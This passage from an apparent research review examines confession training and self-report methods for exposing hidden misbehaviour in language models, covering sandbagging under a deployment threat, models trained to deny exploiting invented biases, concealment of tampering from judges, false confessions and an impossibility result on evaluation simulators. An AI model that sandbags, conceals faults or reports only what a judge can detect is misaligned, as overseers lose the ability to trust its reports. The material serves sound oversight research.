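- mention the behaviour without counting it as a failure;
- say that it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred;
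- not mention it; or
- deny it.

Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the original model usually denied any bad behaviour or didn't mention it. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to report a failure and less likely to report uncertainty.

The training probably made confessions more thorough, but it may not have made the model more honest. The researchers examined the errors that the model made before confession training and found no deliberate omissions, so there was apparently no deception for the training to remove. The confession judge also tended to give longer confessions higher grades, and a longer confession is more likely to mention any given fault. On some tests, the model became slightly more likely to admit things it had not done. More thorough confessions are useful, but these tests cannot show whether a reward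 for confessing would overcome a reward for concealment.

On one test, the confessions seemed to get worse. The test measured *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The researchers told the model that the company would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. But an evaluator needs to know the motive, because a model that found the questions hard would also submit wrong answers. The researchers accept that confessions are better at showing what a model did than why. To find out why, an evaluator can run the same test without the threat and see whether the score goes up.

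A comparison between confessions and the model's written reasoning supports the same conclusion. A monitor that read confessions often did worse on the tests than one that read the reasoning, though confessions helped in some cases. Some of the tests measure whether a hint or bias influenced an answer, which is again a question about causes. Barak and colleagues add that a confession follows a fixed format and may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. Confessions do have the advantage of working even when the model writes no reasoning.

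### Shared weights

The two rewards are separate, but they train the same network, so any adjustment that makes the answers more pleasing or confident also changes the parameters the model uses to write its confession. A model that has learned to describe its work as successful may do so in its confession too, even though sounding successful earns no reward there. Confession training discourages such habits only where the judge detects them.

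The reproduction with Qwen, for example, added instructions that pressured the model to look compliant. Telling it that a reviewer liked confident answers, or that failed answers would count against it, did not make its confessions less honest. But an instruction to always claim full compliance reduced honest confessions to about 3 per cent of the cases where it had failed, however long it had trained. Ordinary training rewards obedience, and here the model's tendency to obey outweighed what it had learned about confessing.

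A model might also confess honestly only because it can tell that honesty earns the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the late copy of the OpenAI model broke its promises much less often, in 9 per cent of cases, when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A model can tell from a request for a confession which reward applies. An evaluator should therefore not treat honest confessions as a sign that the model's other statements are honest.

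Sharing weights also has an advantage, because the model writing the confession can draw on the internal activations that produced its answer, including any reasoning it did not write down. Barak and colleagues did not test how much this helps.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) provides some evidence. The experiment added a new role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about the assistant in the third person, and its reward depends only on accuracy. The researchers tested it on unfamiliar problems, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. Each score below is the chance that a method rates a case with the behaviour as more suspicious than a case without it.

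| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer in a separate role | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant reports on itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Assistant questioned directly, with no extra training | 0.776 |
| Two outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The separate role added 0.03 to the score and helped on every test, whereas Anthropic's attempt to reserve part of each answer for honest statements had brought no such gain. The training itself mattered more, raising the assistant's score by 0.10 without a separate role. The last row suggests that access to the model's own activations helps, but it probably exaggerates the benefit, because an outside model without this training scored much higher than the two that had it.

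These scores use the token probabilities of the observer's answers. When the observer reasoned first and then stated a probability, it scored only 0.823, even after reinforcement learning that included a Brier score. The stated probability seems to have contained less information than the token probabilities, though the written reasoning may also have affected the score.

Training the observer changes the assistant, because they share weights. The researchers therefore added training steps to keep the assistant close to its original behaviour. Without these steps, the observer might have learned to describe the assistant as it was before the training changed it. The assistant still changed enough that, on average, every other monitoring method worked better on it. This side effect was welcome here, but it shows that a reward for one role can affect the other.

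#### A reporter in a separate adapter

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, train the reporter in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers and on while it reviews the answer, so training the reporter cannot affect the answers.

They tested this on the copy of Anthropic's audited model that had learned to exploit 52 invented biases and deny doing so. Half the answers exploited a bias.

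| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Audited model, no adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Audited model with adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama knew nothing about the invented biases, so it must have caught its 46 per cent by noticing oddities in the text. The adapter caught about twice as many, and some of its reviews named the bias. Like the self-report training that Li and colleagues used, the adapter also worked on objectives that its training examples did not mention. The figures may be slightly too high, because Dietz and colleagues tried two to four review prompts for each version and reported the best result.

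The adapter protects the answers from the reviewer's training, but it doesn't fully protect the reviewer from habits learned in answering, because the reviewer still runs mostly on the original weights. The experiment does show that a few extra weights can overcome a habit of denial that was deliberately trained into the model.

### Faults that the judge cannot check

Critics on an internet forum objected that the case for confessions fails when a fault is subtle. An admission is easy to check, but a claim that nothing went wrong is as hard to check as the answer itself. One critic imagined a model that has tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing this, and a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it inaccurate. A model that confesses only to a few trivial faults then passes 99.9 per cent of the time, while one that admits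 the tampering passes 95 per cent. In the notation above, *d* is greater than *v*.

The company's researchers replied that they were giving the judge more computing time than the model and adding a heavy penalty for leaving any tampering out of the confession. The penalty would have to be very heavy. Suppose an accepted confession earns 1, a rejected admission earns 0, and a concealment that the judge discovers loses P. In the critic's example, admitting the tampering earns 0.95 on average and concealing it earns 0.999 − 0.001P, so P must be more than 49 for admitting to score higher. With a better judge, which notices 1 per cent of concealments instead of 0.1 per cent, a penalty just above 4 is enough.

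The critic suggested a bonus for the worst fault that the model accurately admits. This could work even for faults that are hard to explain, but if the judge understands only a fifth of honest explanations, the bonus must be about four times the ordinary reward. A model that had done nothing wrong would then get more reward by inventing a fault whenever the judge was more than 20 per cent likely to believe it.

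Models sometimes make false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) asked models about 14 planted behaviours and found that confession rates varied greatly with the behaviour and the wording of the question. A control model that had learned from a harmless teacher also confessed. Its confession was specific and alarming, but it matched none of the planted behaviours, and its details mostly followed from the question.

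The researchers also argue that a model can rarely be sure what the judge will notice, so confessing honestly is the safer choice. They think training could make honest confession automatic. For example, even when it is unclear whether a model should refuse a difficult request, the model can always learn to mention in its confession that the decision was difficult. They concede that such a model might still try to mislead itself by adding material to the conversation that makes its later confession wrong, and say they don't yet know how to prevent this. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used little computing power, and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

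#### An impossibility result

The critics were describing a case of *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training a model to report honestly on things its evaluator cannot observe. Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution.

Suppose a developer trains a model to say whether computer programs are correct, using an engineer's judgements as the answer key, and the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples. The model can then earn a perfect score either by saying whether the program is correct or by saying what the engineer would say. These two policies differ only on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contain no such programs. Friedl and colleagues call a model that follows the second policy an *evaluation simulator*. They prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes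 anywhere outside training, a training method that does not favour one fully capable model over another may produce an evaluation simulator.

The same ambiguity affects confessions. The policies "admit every fault" and "admit every fault the judge would recognise" earn the same reward in training as long as the judge recognises every fault there. If the judge makes predictable mistakes in training, the theorem described earlier implies that a fully capable model will follow the second policy.

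The result depends on several assumptions:

- *Feedback on behaviour.* The reward depends only on what the evaluator can observe, which includes the model's answers but not its beliefs.
- *Indifference.* Training has no tendency to produce an honest model rather than an equally capable simulator.
- *Shared concepts.* The model and the evaluator divide the world into the same variables, and the model is never wrong about what it directly observes.

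The last assumption makes honesty easier to define and achieve, so dropping it would probably not help, but dropping one of the other two might. The theorem shows only that a simulator may result, not how likely that is. OpenAI argues that training finds honest confessions first because they are the path of least resistance, which amounts to rejecting the indifference assumption. The word-count experiment supports this for a fault that the judge could easily verify. For subtle faults, there is little evidence either way. Varying the judges during training might help, because a simulator would have to predict each judge while an honest model would not.

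Friedl and colleagues suggest dropping the first assumption instead and basing feedback on the model's internals. This requires a measure of the model's beliefs that stays accurate while training rewards the model for matching it.

Developers can also give the judge more information. They could set up tasks with a hidden way to cheat, and reward the model for admitting when it cheats. The judge would then detect cheating that it could never have found alone. Researchers train the observer on a similar principle, checking its answers against samples of the assistant's behaviour that the observer hasn't seen. Both methods give the judge correct answers about what a model does, but they don't guarantee honest reports about faults that the developers haven't thought of, or about what the model believed when it answered.
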